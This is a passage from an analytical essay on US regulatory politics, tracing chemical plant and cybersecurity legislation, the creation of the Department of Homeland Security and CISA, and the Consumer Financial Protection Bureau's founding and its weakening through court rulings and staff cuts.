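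The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cost private firms less than $115 million a year, partly because many plants had already started similar work. It also assumed that the EPA would not force firms to redesign their processes or replace their chemicals, since the agency did not expect to use that power. The trade groups fought hardest against that power. Like opponents of the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, they judged the mandate by the most it would allow the agency to do.

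The groups also objected to having the EPA as the regulator. One of their advertisements said that people with faulty wiring call an electrician, and asked why Congress would not have the Department of Homeland Security oversee the security of critical infrastructure. A farm bureau official told a reporter about the EPA, "you give them an inch, they take 10,000 miles." The industry was thus recommending a department that did not yet exist over an agency it knew and feared. The law that later created the department gave it no power to regulate chemical plants.

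On September 10, Inhofe and five other Republicans who had voted for the bill in committee wrote to their colleagues that it "misses the mark". Common Cause found that members of the chemistry council had given more than $50 million to parties and federal candidates since 1995, and over $850,000 to the eight senators who wrote letters criticizing the bill. These figures show that the industry had access, but they are weak evidence that it bought votes, because the donors included companies such as General Electric and the drug maker Eli Lilly, which had plenty of other business before Congress.

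The EPA also opposed Corzine's bill and planned its own Clean Air Act rule, which it said would be quicker, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Chemical Security Heats Up*. The White House stopped that plan in the summer of 2002. *Dick Cheney's Dangerous Son-in-Law*, a 2007 Type Investigations article very critical of the administration, quotes a former White House official who said that everyone involved expected companies to sue and win, because a single clause in an old law could not support such a large program.

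### The new department and its labor rules

President Bush at first resisted creating a new department and relied on Tom Ridge's small White House office. In June 2002 he proposed moving 22 agencies, with about 170,000 employees, into a Department of Homeland Security. According to American Compass, they ranged from the Coast Guard and the Secret Service to the Environmental Measurements Laboratory. Bush left out the FBI and the CIA, which fits Zegart's view that existing security agencies are good at defending their independence. The House passed its version on July 26 by 295 to 132.

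Corzine intended to attach his bill to the Senate's version. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry pans new EPA security proposal for refineries and chemical plants* (2002) reported that oil trade groups complained the EPA would be able to "micromanage" the security of refineries and pipelines. Corzine's amendment was one of roughly 300, and the Senate never got to it because debate stalled over the rights of the department's own staff.

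Bush wanted the new secretary to be able to replace civil service rules on pay, discipline and appeals with a separate system. He also wanted to keep the power to remove groups of employees from union bargaining on national security grounds. Federal workers' unions objected, and most Senate Democrats supported them. Bush argued that managers needed to move people quickly in an emergency. Democrats answered that nobody had shown how union membership had hurt security. In September and October the Senate repeatedly failed to end debate, and Congress left for the elections without passing a law.

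Republicans made the delay a campaign issue. In Georgia they attacked Senator Max Cleland, a Democrat who had lost three limbs in Vietnam, for voting against the president's version of the bill. He lost his seat, and Republicans won control of the Senate. The House passed a new version on November 13 by 299 votes to 121. Its labor provisions required the department to consult the unions and go through mediation, but then let the department impose its plans. The Senate passed the bill on November 19 by 90 votes to 9, and Bush signed it on November 25. Federal courts blocked much of the resulting labor system in 2005 and 2006.

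The 90 votes are therefore a poor measure of how controversial the department was. An organized interest group had held up the bill for about two months over the department's internal design, as unions and employers had done with the workplace safety bill in 1970, and gave way only after an election. The bill also offered benefits to business. It protected information that companies volunteered about weaknesses in their infrastructure from public disclosure. The House had added protection from lawsuits for makers of a vaccine preservative, and the Senate rejected, by 52 votes to 47, an attempt to remove this and several other favors. Congress repealed the vaccine clause a few months later.

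Corzine tried to attach the chemical bill to the must-pass homeland security bill, but the attempt failed because senators were in too much of a hurry to take on a fight with the chemical industry. House members had gone home after passing their November text, so any change by the Senate risked delaying the new department until the next year. The Senate also voted to limit debate, which restricted new amendments.

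### How chemical plants got their rules

Corzine reintroduced his bill in January 2003 with few changes beyond the department's name, according to Government Executive's *Senator reintroduces chemical plant security bill* (2003). The new department could not regulate security at the plants, and two months later senior officials met to finish a proposal to let the EPA do it. Philip Perry, the general counsel of the White House budget office and the vice president's son-in-law, told them that the proposal would be "dead on arrival" in Congress, and the White House would not let the EPA regulate the plants.

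New Jersey broke the deadlock in November 2005, when its acting governor ordered the state's 43 riskiest plants to write security plans and consider safer technology. Companies now had a reason to want a mild federal law that overrode stricter state rules. Senators Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, had a bill that neither required safer technology nor preempted state rules. The industry's allies failed to add preemption. In June 2006 the homeland security committee approved the bill unanimously, but Inhofe blocked it from reaching the floor.

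The solution was a rider of about 740 words that negotiators added to the department's annual spending bill that autumn. It let the department require high-risk plants to assess their weaknesses and write security plans, and fine or close plants that refused. That was close to the core of Corzine's bill. But the department could not insist on any particular security measure, citizens could not sue to enforce the law, and thousands of water plants were exempt. The authority would also expire after three years.

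The text did not mention state laws, but in December 2006 the department claimed the power to override them. Collins accused it of creating authority "out of whole cloth". CBS News reported that New Jersey politicians then pushed for a clause protecting stricter state rules, and Congress enacted one at the end of 2007.

HuffPost's *Bush, Industry Block Anti-Terror Regulations For Chemical Plants* reports that the chemistry industry welcomed the rider and the regulations that followed. Christine Todd Whitman, who had run the EPA when the White House stopped its plan, later called the regulations "extremely limited" in a letter quoted in the Center for Public Integrity's *Former Bush EPA chief sounds alarm on chemical security*. Even so, the rider gave the department binding power over an industry that had defeated the same basic duty four years earlier.

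The difference was who held the power and how tightly Congress limited it. The industry's preferred regulator existed by then, which probably helped, but New Jersey's order better explains the timing. As with the EPA in 1970, Congress avoided a separate vote on the contested question. The clause was part of the department's budget, and members could hardly reject the whole budget over it.

Because the authority was temporary, Congress had to renew it every few years, and it did so until 2023. On July 25 of that year the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to passing it quickly in the Senate, and the authority lapsed on July 28. A program with an expiry date ends if Congress does nothing, whereas a reorganization plan in 1970 had taken effect because Congress did nothing. One senator can therefore end a program that almost everyone in the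 House supports by objecting when the Senate has little time to vote. This made the expiry date a more valuable concession to the industry than it had seemed in 2006.

### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

Lieberman and Collins next tried to protect the computer systems that run power grids, pipelines and banks. Their first bill, in February 2012, would have let the Department of Homeland Security set mandatory requirements for the most critical systems. The Chamber of Commerce opposed it. In July the senators replaced it with a bill that made the standards voluntary. A new National Cybersecurity Council of federal officials, chaired by the homeland security secretary, would identify critical systems, assess the risks and persuade companies to adopt recommended practices, according to Vote Smart's *See How Your Politicians Voted*. Companies that joined would receive benefits such as some protection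 from lawsuits.

So the bill's sponsors had turned a binding rule into a new body with a voluntary program, the change that is supposed to make a bill easier to pass. Some businesses still objected that the bill would invite too much regulation, as Dark Reading's *Chamber of Commerce puts weight behind defeat of cybersecurity bill* (2012) reported. Their concern had a basis, because the bill allowed agencies that already regulated an industry, such as electricity, to make the council's practices compulsory there.

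On August 2 a motion to end debate received 52 votes to 46, eight short of the 60 it needed, according to The Hill's *Cybersecurity Act fails Senate vote* (2012). Republican leaders complained that Democrats were forcing the bill through without enough debate. Lieberman thought the Senate could have finished in September if Republicans had agreed to a limited list of relevant amendments (Nextgov's *Cybersecurity bill fails to advance in Senate* (2012)). The vote came three months before a presidential election, so it is hard to tell how much this dispute mattered on its own.

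The Senate tried again on November 14, after the election. Lieberman argued that the bill covered only systems whose failure could cause mass casualties or catastrophic economic damage (Congressional Record (2012)). He also pointed to a computer attack two weeks after the first vote. The motion failed again, by 51 votes to 47. Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, said of the sponsors' concessions, "it's not enough for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce", according to The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time*.

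Parts of the bill survived separately. In February 2013 President Obama ordered the government's standards institute to write voluntary security guidelines, which did not require a vote in Congress. In December 2015 Congress attached a measure to a spending bill that encouraged companies to share information about threats and protected them from lawsuits for doing so. Companies had wanted this protection all along, and breaking up the 2012 bill let them get it without accepting the standards.

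### The agency of 2018

The Department of Homeland Security already had an office for protecting infrastructure and government networks, the National Protection and Programs Directorate. Its managers had complained for years that nobody outside Washington understood its name or purpose. In 2018 Congress turned it into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose director reports to the secretary.

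Neither chamber took a recorded vote on the bill, and President Trump signed it on November 16. The new agency inherited the chemical security program, but the law gave it no new regulatory authority. The agency mostly advised companies, ran defenses for civilian federal agencies and helped states protect their election systems. Companies that had fought the 2012 bill had no obvious reason to oppose this one.

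The comparison with 2012 is less reliable than the one from 2002 because the two bills were six years apart, a Republican Senate had replaced a Democratic one, and by 2018 there was no rival bill with binding standards. These companies also already knew the office from years of working with the government voluntarily. CISA's easy passage is good evidence that Congress will rename and strengthen an existing office when nobody has to obey it, but it is little evidence of whether a new regulator could have passed in the same year.

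### The incident-reporting law

Companies often keep cyberattacks quiet, so the government may learn of a campaign only after many firms have been hit. In May 2021 criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel, and the company paid a ransom. Senators from both parties then proposed requiring firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Their bill would have let the government fine firms up to 0.5 percent of annual revenue for each day they failed to report.

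The final text was milder. Companies would have 72 hours to report an attack and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. In place of the fines, CISA could demand information, then issue a subpoena, and finally ask the Justice Department to go to court. In December 2021 negotiators left the measure out of the annual defense bill. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised fears of attacks on American networks, and the Senate passed a version in March without objection. Congress put the final text into a large spending bill, which President Biden signed on March 15.

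The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act is therefore a specific rule with large gaps. The two time limits are in the statute, but Congress left CISA to decide which companies must report and what counts as a serious attack. CISA proposed a rule defining both in April 2024. It would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies in those sectors would usually have to report if they were too big to count as small businesses, and some organizations, such as certain hospitals, would have to report whatever their size.

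Industry groups objected to the proposed rule's reach, cost and overlap with other reporting duties. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for a final rule and then its own target of May 2026. It also postponed public meetings planned for the spring because a shutdown had left the Department of Homeland Security without funding, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). The shutdown lasted 75 days because senators were fighting over immigration enforcement, which belongs to the same department. Congress had merged 22 agencies into the department in 2002, so a dispute over one agency could hold up funding for the others.

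CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, after missing its September target as well. In mid-November the review was still under way and the reporting duties were not yet in force (MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026)). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that they will begin in early 2027, almost five years after the law passed. Until then, reporting to CISA is voluntary for private companies unless another law applies to them.

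### The agency's staff and budget

While CISA was writing the rule, it lost about a third of its workforce. Many conservatives resented its earlier work on election misinformation, which they regarded as censorship. In April 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people. Roughly 1,000 left in the first months of Trump's second term, many through buyouts, according to *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The administration's budget for 2026 proposed cutting CISA from 3,732 positions to 2,649.

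Its 2027 budget proposed further cuts. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny* (2026) puts the reduction at $385 million and about 867 positions, while ProPublica's *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* (2026) gives $700 million and perhaps 900 layoffs. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a smaller cut of roughly 10 percent, according to Maui Now's *Case votes against DHS spending bill* (2026). Mark Amodei, the Nevada Republican who presented the bill, said in *Amodei Remarks at FY27 Homeland Security Bill Subcommittee Markup* (2026) that CISA had "strayed from the authority given to it by Congress".

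By the autumn the administration was partly reversing itself. On November 25 the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and planned to hire over 400 more (MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026)). According to figures cited at a Senate hearing six days earlier, the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Even if CISA makes all the planned hires, it will probably not make up the difference.

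Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2018 without a recorded vote, and the agency had few protections. Its director serves under the homeland security secretary, and the administration could push out a third of its staff without Congress repealing any law. A fixed term for the director or separate funding might have slowed the cuts, but either would have given opponents something to object to in 2018. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in 2026, would also place its powers in the Department of Homeland Security.

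### Splitting opponents or giving them little to oppose

The two cases produced six measures in twenty years, and they allow a comparison of two explanations for why new bodies passed easily. One is that creating a new body splits the groups that would unite against a rule. The other is that these bodies passed easily because they could not compel anyone.

| Measure | New or redesigned body | New binding power over firms | Result |
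|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Security Act, 2002 | No | Yes, for the EPA | Approved in committee 19–0, then died |
| Homeland Security Act, 2002 | Yes | Hardly any | Enacted, Senate vote 90–9 |
| Chemical security rider, 2006 | No | Yes, limited and temporary | Enacted in a spending bill |
| Cybersecurity Act, 2012 | Yes, a council | Only through existing regulators | Blocked 52–46 and 51–47 |
| CISA law, 2018 | Yes, a redesigned office | No | Enacted without a recorded vote |
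| Incident-reporting law, 2022 | No | Yes, for CISA | Enacted in a spending bill |

In 2002 the chemical, oil and farm groups opposed Corzine's bill together and recommended the new department together. If creating an agency split a rule's opponents, we would expect these groups to have disagreed about the department. The one serious fight over it was between the president and the unions, who had no stake in chemical plants. In 2018 hardly anyone opposed CISA, so there was no coalition to split.

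The lack of binding power fits these two cases better. The Homeland Security Act and the CISA law moved or renamed offices and left private firms' duties almost unchanged. Companies that feared the EPA could support the Department of Homeland Security, because they could point to a weak new body when arguing against a strong rule. The department was therefore both easier to vote for than the chemical bill and a substitute for it.

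The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 failed even though the council it proposed could not have compelled anyone directly. Businesses treated the council as the first stage of regulation, as they had treated the proposed consumer protection agency in the 1970s. Companies seem to look at the powers a body might acquire, and its sponsors' earlier drafts are an obvious clue. The 2012 sponsors had asked for mandatory standards five months before they offered voluntary ones. When Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2018, nobody was asking for mandatory standards, and companies already knew the office that became the agency.

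The companies' suspicion was reasonable, because within four years of creating CISA, Congress told it to write binding rules. Supporters of regulation can take this as evidence that a modest agency can be a first step. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) quotes the head of a compliance company who expects the reporting law to turn CISA into "a meaningful enforcement authority". His firm profits from that prospect, but the law does give CISA subpoena power.

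It is less certain that CISA's existence made the law easier to pass. The Department of Homeland Security could have collected the reports in 2012. The 2022 law also required much less of companies than the first version of the 2012 bill, since reporting an attack costs less than preventing one, and it followed a pipeline shutdown and the outbreak of a war. CISA probably helped because firms would be reporting to an agency that had mostly advised them and had little history of punishing them. I know of no comparable bill from those years without such an agency, so I can only guess at the size of the effect.

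Congress eventually created binding power over firms in 2006 and 2022. Both times it gave the power to an existing department or agency, put the text in a spending bill and removed the parts that business disliked most. Both laws also depended on later decisions. The 2006 chemical program ended when one senator objected to its renewal. The 2022 law sets exact time limits for reporting, but no company has to meet them until the White House approves the definitions written by an agency with a third fewer staff.

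## 2007 to 2026: The consumer finance bureau and the loss of agency independence

Congress gave the homeland security agencies very little power over firms, but in the same period it gave a great deal to a new financial regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB can write rules for mortgages, credit cards and payday loans, examine lenders and sue them. Industry fought its creation harder than almost any other part of the financial reform of 2009 and 2010, although a law with specific rules for credit cards had just passed easily. This is evidence against the view that creating an agency is easier than enacting specific rules.

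### An easy rule and a hard agency

In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, proposed a loan regulator modelled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission. She pointed out that the government kept dangerous toasters off the market but not mortgages likely to make families lose their homes. Several agencies already shared responsibility for consumer lending. In *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, Levitin (2013) calls consumer protection their "orphan mission", because bank regulators ranked it below bank profitability and lenders could exploit the differences between regulators.

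Congress also considered specific rules. A 2007 bill on predatory lending would have made mortgage lenders check that borrowers could repay, but the Senate never voted on it. The credit card law of May 2009 stopped issuers from raising the interest rate on most existing balances and required 45 days' notice of other increases.

| Measure | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predatory lending bill, 2007 | Specific rules for mortgage lenders | Passed the House 291–127, no Senate vote |
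| Credit card law, May 2009 | Specific rules for card issuers | Enacted, House 361–64, Senate 90–5 |
| Cap of 15 percent on card interest, May 2009 | Specific rule | Rejected by the Senate, 33–60 |
| Council of existing regulators in place of a new agency, December 2009 | Weaker new body | Rejected by the House, 208–223 |
| Limit on debit card fees, May 2010 | New power for the Federal Reserve | Added by the Senate, 64–33 |
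| Financial reform including the bureau, July 2010 | New agency with binding power | Enacted, House 237–192, Senate 60–39 |

The credit card law passed easily, but it had an advantage that the table does not show. The Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, had adopted similar rules in December 2008, so card issuers were already preparing to comply. Congress mostly made the rules take effect sooner and wrote them into law. The interest cap, which would have cost the same companies far more, lost badly.

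The limit on debit card fees also passed despite opposition from the banks, which collected the fees from shops. Retailers lobbied for it, so the banks faced an organised opponent. Consumer groups supported borrowers but had much less money.

Lenders objected to the bureau's breadth. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported a strong agency, reported that banks, finance companies and card issuers spent $42 million on lobbying in the first half of 2009. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce ran advertisements warning that the new agency could regulate even a local butcher who let customers pay later. The same strategy had worked against the consumer protection agency in the 1970s.

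The parties divided over the bureau too, as Lowi would have predicted. The House passed the reform bill by 223 to 202 in December 2009 with no Republican votes, and only three House Republicans voted for the final version. In the Senate, votes from three Republicans got the bill past a filibuster. Lowi had expected parties to replace interest groups in fights over structure, but in this case interest groups fought as well.

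The two laws are not perfectly comparable. The card law covered one product, while the bureau would be able to regulate most consumer lending for decades, so lenders had good reason to fight the bureau harder. The crash of September 2008 also came after the mortgage bill stalled and before the later bills passed. The mortgage bill's main rules eventually became law in the 2010 Act that created the bureau.

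### What opponents obtained

The Obama administration first proposed a separate executive agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2010). In March 2010 Christopher Dodd, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate banking committee, put the agency inside the Federal Reserve instead, hoping to win over senators who disliked a free-standing one.

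The move was a smaller concession to them than it seemed, and it made the agency stronger. Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* explains that the Federal Reserve's board could not review the bureau's rules, lawsuits or budget. The president would appoint the director, and the bureau's money would come from the Federal Reserve's income, without an annual vote in Congress. The law also gave the director a five-year term and let the president remove the director only for cause. Romano's *Does Agency Structure Affect Agency Decisionmaking?* (2019) compared the bureau with the SEC, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the regulator of futures markets. She found the bureau "by a wide margin" the most insulated from Congress.

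Another concession let a council of financial regulators cancel a bureau rule that would endanger the banking system. Two-thirds of the council's ten voting members must agree. Bloomberg Law's *How the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Ensnared Auto Dealers* points out that one of the ten is the bureau's director, who is unlikely to vote against his own rule. Seven of the other nine must therefore agree. The council never used this power in its first decade.

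Exemptions for particular firms took away much more. The bureau examines only banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Smaller banks must follow its rules, but their existing regulators check whether they comply. Consumer Watchdog calculated that an early version of this exemption removed 98 percent of banks from full oversight. It also complained that another amendment gave lenders partial preemption by letting a federal bank regulator override some state laws.

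Car dealers won a complete exemption from the bureau, although Americans owed more on cars than on credit cards. Streetsblog USA's *How Car Dealers Wiggled Out of the Democrats' Consumer Protection Bill* (2009) reports that a House committee approved the exemption by more than two to one, even though its chairman, Barney Frank, opposed it. The Congressional Record (2010) shows that in May 2010 the Senate voted 60 to 30 for a motion by Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas that its negotiators accept the House exemption. Military groups objected that some dealers preyed on soldiers, and joined consumer and civil rights organisations in a letter described in the Consumer Federation of America's *Reject Auto Dealer Carve-Out from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2010), but the exemption stayed in the bill.

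Dealers had businesses in nearly every district, and their request for an exemption was simple. Granting it removed them from the coalition against the bill without changing anything for the large banks. This is the best evidence in the episode that an agency's design can divide its opponents, but sponsors can write exemptions into a specific rule just as easily.

The last obstacle was a specific cost, a $19 billion tax on banks that negotiators had added. Senator Scott Brown of Massachusetts, one of the three Republicans the sponsors needed, could accept an agency that might cost banks money for years, but he indicated that he might withdraw his support over the tax. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Creates Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2010) recounts how the negotiators met again on June 29 and dropped the tax. The House passed the new text the next day, the Senate followed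 on July 15, and President Obama signed it on July 21.

### Opposition after the vote

Until the bureau had a director, the 2010 Act let it use the powers it took over from older agencies, but not most of its new powers over nonbank lenders. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators, enough to sustain a filibuster, wrote that they would confirm nobody until Congress changed the bureau's structure. They wanted a board instead of a single director, annual funding votes and a stronger check by bank regulators. *The Financial Services Industry's Misguided Quest to Undermine the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (Wilmarth, 2012) defended the bureau against this campaign.

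In December 2011 the Senate voted 53 to 45 to end debate on the nomination of Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio, to lead the bureau, short of the 60 votes needed. Obama appointed him a month later without the Senate's consent, during what the White House called a recess. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that other appointments Obama had made on the same day were invalid. By then the Senate had confirmed Cordray, by 66 votes to 34, after Democrats threatened to abolish the filibuster for such nominations. Because the agency needed a confirmed director, which a specific rule would not have, a minority that had lost the vote on the law was able to keep it from using its full powers or leave its authority in doubt for two years.

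Opponents could also attack the bureau's rules one at a time. A 1996 law, the Congressional Review Act, lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by simple majorities if the president signs. In 2017 the bureau used a power expressly granted by the 2010 Act to issue a rule letting customers join class actions against banks. The Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel it. If Congress had written the same rule into the Act, opponents would have needed 60 Senate votes to end debate on a repeal.

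Romano found that the bureau used public notice and comment, the usual procedure for binding rules, significantly less than the other three agencies. It relied more on guidance, which is quicker to issue but easier to withdraw. For example, the bureau influenced car dealers who were exempt from its authority by telling their lenders how it would judge the lenders. Congress cancelled that guidance in 2018. Romano's comparison covers only four agencies, so it cannot prove that insulation caused the difference. It still gives opponents a reason to distrust an agency they cannot easily control.

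### The courts and independent agencies

Since 1935, the promise that agencies would be independent of the president had rested on a Supreme Court case, Humphrey's Executor. President Roosevelt had fired a member of the FTC over policy, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court ruled for the commissioner's estate, reasoning that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court, so the president did not need full control over its members.

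Seila Law v. CFPB (2020) began when a California law firm refused to hand documents to the bureau. By five votes to four, the Court held that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove a director who ran an agency alone and held significant executive power. It left the rest of the bureau in place, and in 2021 it extended the ruling to another agency with a single head. Conservatives had attacked the protection for years, but Joe Biden was the first president to benefit from the ruling after a change of party. His administration forced out Donald Trump's director on its first day. Trump fired Biden's director in February 2025.

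Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) weakened agencies in a different way, by ending Chevron deference, the practice since 1984 of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but it has to do so clearly. A vague mandate, which Aranson and colleagues had compared to a lottery ticket, now leaves more of the outcome to judges.

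In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) the Court declined to go further. The Federal Communications Commission requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power to tax because it did not set the amount. Six justices held that the statute gave the commission enough guidance, so Congress can still delegate broadly. The Court also let a private company help run the fund because the commission kept the final say. That condition matters to the constitutional objections to an AI self-regulatory body.

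In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with" his priorities. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the same clause of the FTC's law as *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the clause was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues firms under some 80 statutes, so the president must be able to remove its commissioners.

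The ruling formally covers only the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects most members of the dozens of commissions with similar clauses to serve at the president's pleasure from now on. Trump had already fired Democrats from other commissions, including those that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

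The main exception is the Federal Reserve. In Trump v. Cook, decided on the same day, the Court sided with Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to fire. *A President Unbound*, a law review comment on the two cases, notes that her term runs until 2038. Placing a new regulator inside the central bank might not protect it, though. Congress put the consumer bureau there, and its director still lost protection from removal in 2020.

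### Did insulation make delegation possible?

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority in Slaughter but wrote separately that Congress would "very possibly not" have given these agencies so much power if it had known the president would control them. James Landis, who helped draft the securities laws, observed in 1938 that Congress tended to grant broad powers to independent agencies. The political scientist Marver Bernstein wrote in 1955 that many of these grants might not have passed if the agencies had not been independent. The three dissenting justices agreed that insulating the agencies from presidential control had been important to Congress.

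If they are right, insulation was part of what passage required, since members could then vote to delegate without adding to the power of a president they distrusted. That would fit Epstein and O'Halloran's finding that Congress grants less discretion when the other party holds the White House.

Protection against removal probably helped some bills pass in earlier decades, but Congress also created strong regulators without it. The EPA and OSHA have large powers, though presidents could always fire their heads. Gorsuch concedes that Congress delegated widely to such agencies, and he mentions in a footnote that SEC commissioners have no formal protection. Congress gave the FTC its broad mandate in 1914, more than twenty years before the Court approved its protection.

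Gorsuch also describes a "ratchet effect". Congress can delegate a power with ordinary majorities, but a president who controls the agency will probably veto a bill to take the power back, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Legislators who expect the other party to win the White House now have more reason to refuse a broad mandate.

### The bureau since 2025

In February 2025 Trump put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in charge of the consumer bureau. Vought had helped write a policy plan that called on Congress to abolish the bureau. KIOS's *1 year into Trump's second term, a consumer watchdog agency* (2026) reports that he ordered the staff to stop work, and that in April about 1,400 of them received layoff notices. The layoffs would have left roughly 200 employees. The staff's union sued, and a federal judge in Washington stopped the layoffs.

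The bureau's independent funding gave it only partial protection. In July 2025 Congress used budget reconciliation to cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve nearly in half. An official who advises the Senate on its rules had objected to an earlier version that cut the maximum to zero.

Later that year the administration argued that the Federal Reserve was operating at a loss and therefore had no money to give the bureau. State attorneys general sued, and the Washington judge rejected the argument in December. The MortgagePoint's *CFPB Plans Return-to-Office Recall as Legal and Funding Battles Intensify* (2026) reports that a judge in California also ruled against the administration in March, ordering the bureau to keep requesting money. The administration appealed. It had also cancelled the lease on the bureau's headquarters.

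In June 2026 an appeals court in Washington upheld the order against mass layoffs (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). By then the administration had a smaller plan to dismiss around half of the remaining staff, which the appeals court left for the trial judge to review (Law360, *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*). At a hearing in July, Trump's nominee for director said he had an "open mind" about how many workers the bureau needed (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*).

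Even without mass layoffs, the bureau now does much less. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, by the office that audits the government for Congress, gives these figures:

- The bureau lost 679 employees, almost 40 percent of its staff, between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures.
- The new layoff plan would bring the total reduction to 67 percent, or 1,152 positions.
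- Managers closed 83 percent of the examinations then under way and dismissed or withdrew 57 percent of enforcement cases.
- Under its new priorities the bureau has started one enforcement case, compared with between 8 and 56 a year before.

The bureau told GAO that the changes reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of its legal authority. *CFPB on "life support" one year after it was targeted for shutdown*, by the advocacy group Consumer Reports, counts 67 withdrawn guidance documents and estimates that the abandoned cases could have returned more than $3 billion to customers. That figure assumes the bureau would have won those cases.

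The statute has protected the bureau's existence better than its work. Courts could enforce a clear duty to request funds and stop the administration from dismantling an agency that Congress had created, but they have much less power to make a reluctant director open an investigation.

### How long agencies and rules last

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, studied 423 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 250 (59 percent) had ended by the last year of the study. He estimated how various features changed an agency's chance of surviving 50 years, holding other features at their average.

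Agencies created by statute were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to survive than those created by the executive. The estimated chance of survival was about 60 percent for agencies outside the normal White House budget review and 20 percent for the rest. It was about 35 percent for agencies whose leaders had fixed terms, compared with 25 percent for others, and limits on how many members could come from one party more than doubled it. Regulators had a 48 percent chance of surviving, compared with 25 percent for other agencies. When a new party took the White House, an agency's risk of termination in a given year rose by 65 percent.

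Lewis argues that insulated agencies last longer because they stay closer to what the average member of Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to end them. He assumed this link rather than testing it, because nobody had a measure of policy that worked for every agency. Of the five kinds of insulation he tested, fixed terms also have the least certain estimate. If that estimate is right, losing the protection of fixed terms should shorten agencies' lives only modestly, because they would still have the insulation of statutory creation and separate funding.

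He counts major reorganizations as endings, so four drug agencies that the government merged into a stronger one appear as four terminations, although their work continued. But an agency that survives with most of its cases closed, as the consumer bureau has, still counts as alive.

Congress has abolished two of the oldest economic regulators, in both cases after first reducing their powers. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares and scheduled the board's closure, which came at the start of 1985. The Interstate Commerce Commission, created in 1887, lasted until the end of 1995. Congress had already removed most of its control over railroads and trucks, and moved its remaining powers to a smaller board.

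Lewis did not study specific rules, so his data cannot show whether they last longer than agencies. Some have lasted well, including the Sherman Act and the 1893 ban on dangerous railroad couplings. But Congress repealed the main barriers between commercial and investment banking in 1999, after 66 years, and repeatedly postponed the car emission limits of 1970. These are famous examples and may not be typical.

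The credit card law is a closer comparison because it contains both a specific ban and a standard that it left a regulator to define. It bans raising rates on most existing balances. That ban still applies, and customers can sue over many violations. The law also required late fees to be "reasonable and proportional", and in 2024 the consumer bureau set a limit of $8 for the largest issuers. Banks sued, and the limit never took effect. In April 2025, after the change of president, the bureau's new leaders joined the banks in asking a judge to cancel it, and he did.

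### What a new agency is now worth

Moe had argued that the groups that win an agency insulate it from political control because their opponents may take power later. Without insulation, the agency's value to those groups depends on who is president. Suppose a policy's strength each year is scored from 0 to 10. An insulated agency scores 8 under any president, and a specific rule scores 6 because it covers less and goes out of date. An agency under the president's control scores 10 under a friendly president and 0 under a hostile one.

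If each kind of president is equally likely, the controlled agency averages 5. Supporters of regulation, who used to prefer the agency (8) to the rule (6), should now prefer the rule to the agency (5). An industry that wants as little regulation as possible should switch from the rule to the agency. Supporters should choose the controlled agency only if they expect a friendly president more than 60 percent of the time.

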